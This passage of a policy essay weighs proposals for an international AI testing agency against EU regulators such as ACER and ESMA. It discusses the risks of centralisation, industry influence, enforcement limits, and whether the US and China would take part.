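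The EU also has a court that can restrain its agencies. When ACER added conditions that legislators had not authorised, Germany's energy regulator challenged them and the court struck them out. International courts can usually hear a dispute between governments only if both have accepted their jurisdiction. The founders of an AI agency would therefore have to create a way to appeal its decisions, or governments and developers would have to trust it not to exceed its powers.

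In place of a legislature, Hassabis would use access to the American market, Altman access to AI models, and Belfield access to chips. These could be powerful incentives, but all three depend heavily on the US. A body that relied on them could pressure Kenya or France but could hardly discipline the American government, which already uses control over access for its own purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic briefly had to withdraw them.

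The comparison with Europe is weakest on enforcement. ACER's fallback works because a national regulator cannot ignore a decision it dislikes. If an international AI body told the US to delay a model, the US could ignore it unless Congress had given that decision legal force. OpenAI seems to recognise the importance of national law, as Lehane (2026) writes in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that federal legislation would provide a strong foundation for an international framework.

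### The dangers of centralising

A central body could also make matters worse. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, examined the record of other international institutions and found that a central institution can have more influence and avoid duplicated work. It also helps small countries and charities, which cannot afford to attend meetings of a dozen separate bodies. But it may be slow to set up, hard to change and easy for companies to influence.

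Trade talks show that agreement takes longer as membership grows. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues add that agreement on a new technology is especially difficult when a few countries have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know more than governments, and both are true of AI.

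One reply is that the new body could build on an existing one. The EU opened ESMA less than two years after the de Larosière Group recommended it, partly because ESMA could take over CESR's members and much of its structure. A secretariat could build on the Network in the same way. Doing so would save much less time for an agency with inspectors, because governments would still have to negotiate the inspectors' powers.

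A testing body can still be too rigid after it opens. A test that is demanding one year may be far too easy the next, and a treaty that named the test would be difficult to amend. Cihon and colleagues suggest regular renegotiation and clauses that make rules expire. A treaty could also leave the tests to technical staff, as Hassabis would with his quarterly updates. A bad institution is harder to fix than an outdated test. Cihon and colleagues warn that a poorly designed body could be worse than none, because if it survives without achieving much, governments may use its existence as an excuse not to create a better one.

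Industry influence is a problem for both centralised and loose arrangements. Lobbyists can concentrate their efforts on a single body, while a scattered system favours the richest companies because only they can send staff to every meeting. The proposals differ in how well they protect against this. The IAPS proposal would let companies join selected working groups but give them no formal part in decisions. Hassabis's plan would rely mostly on industry money, so the independent majority on the board would matter a great deal. The plan would be safer still if companies had to pay a fixed fee regardless of their test results.

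Wide membership can also require weaker rules. To let the US join the 2015 Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, negotiators made most of its targets non-binding, and the US later left anyway. A UN body for AI would face similar pressure to weaken its rules, as well as disagreement about its main purpose. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, governments ranked help with building expertise first, while most other groups put safety first. A body with 193 members might therefore spend more on training than on testing, which would help many countries but do little to reconcile different institutes' scores.

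Cihon and colleagues recommended monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict one another, work together and fill gaps on their own, but did not conclude that AI governance should stay scattered. The Network partly meets these criteria, because its members have tested models together and written common guidance. It does worse at filling gaps, since it has not published guidance on testing agents or interpreting results.

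### With or without the US and China

A body that included neither the US nor China would cover at most about 10% of the computing power in the UN panel's estimate. Belfield thinks an alliance with the US but not China is more likely than one with both. Such an alliance could cover up to 85%, which is enough to make it worthwhile, although it would have no right to test Chinese models before release.

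China is unlikely to accept an American-led forum. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that China called instead for a global organisation open to every country. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai. The same month, a Chinese government-linked academy invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and evaluation work. If this became a rival testing system, a developer that disliked one system's results could point to a better score from the other. The two systems could still compare methods on downloadable models, because neither would need the other's permission to test them.

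American participation is uncertain too. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not mention testing directly and gives NIST only a consultative role. They could not tell whether the arrangement would connect with US CAISI's evaluations. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish the framework. Unless it is published, other institutes cannot adopt its methods or check whether theirs are compatible.

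Companies can partly make up for their government's absence. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration although the US did not, and they can give foreign institutes access to their models by agreement. But these agreements are fragile, as the interruption of British access in September showed.
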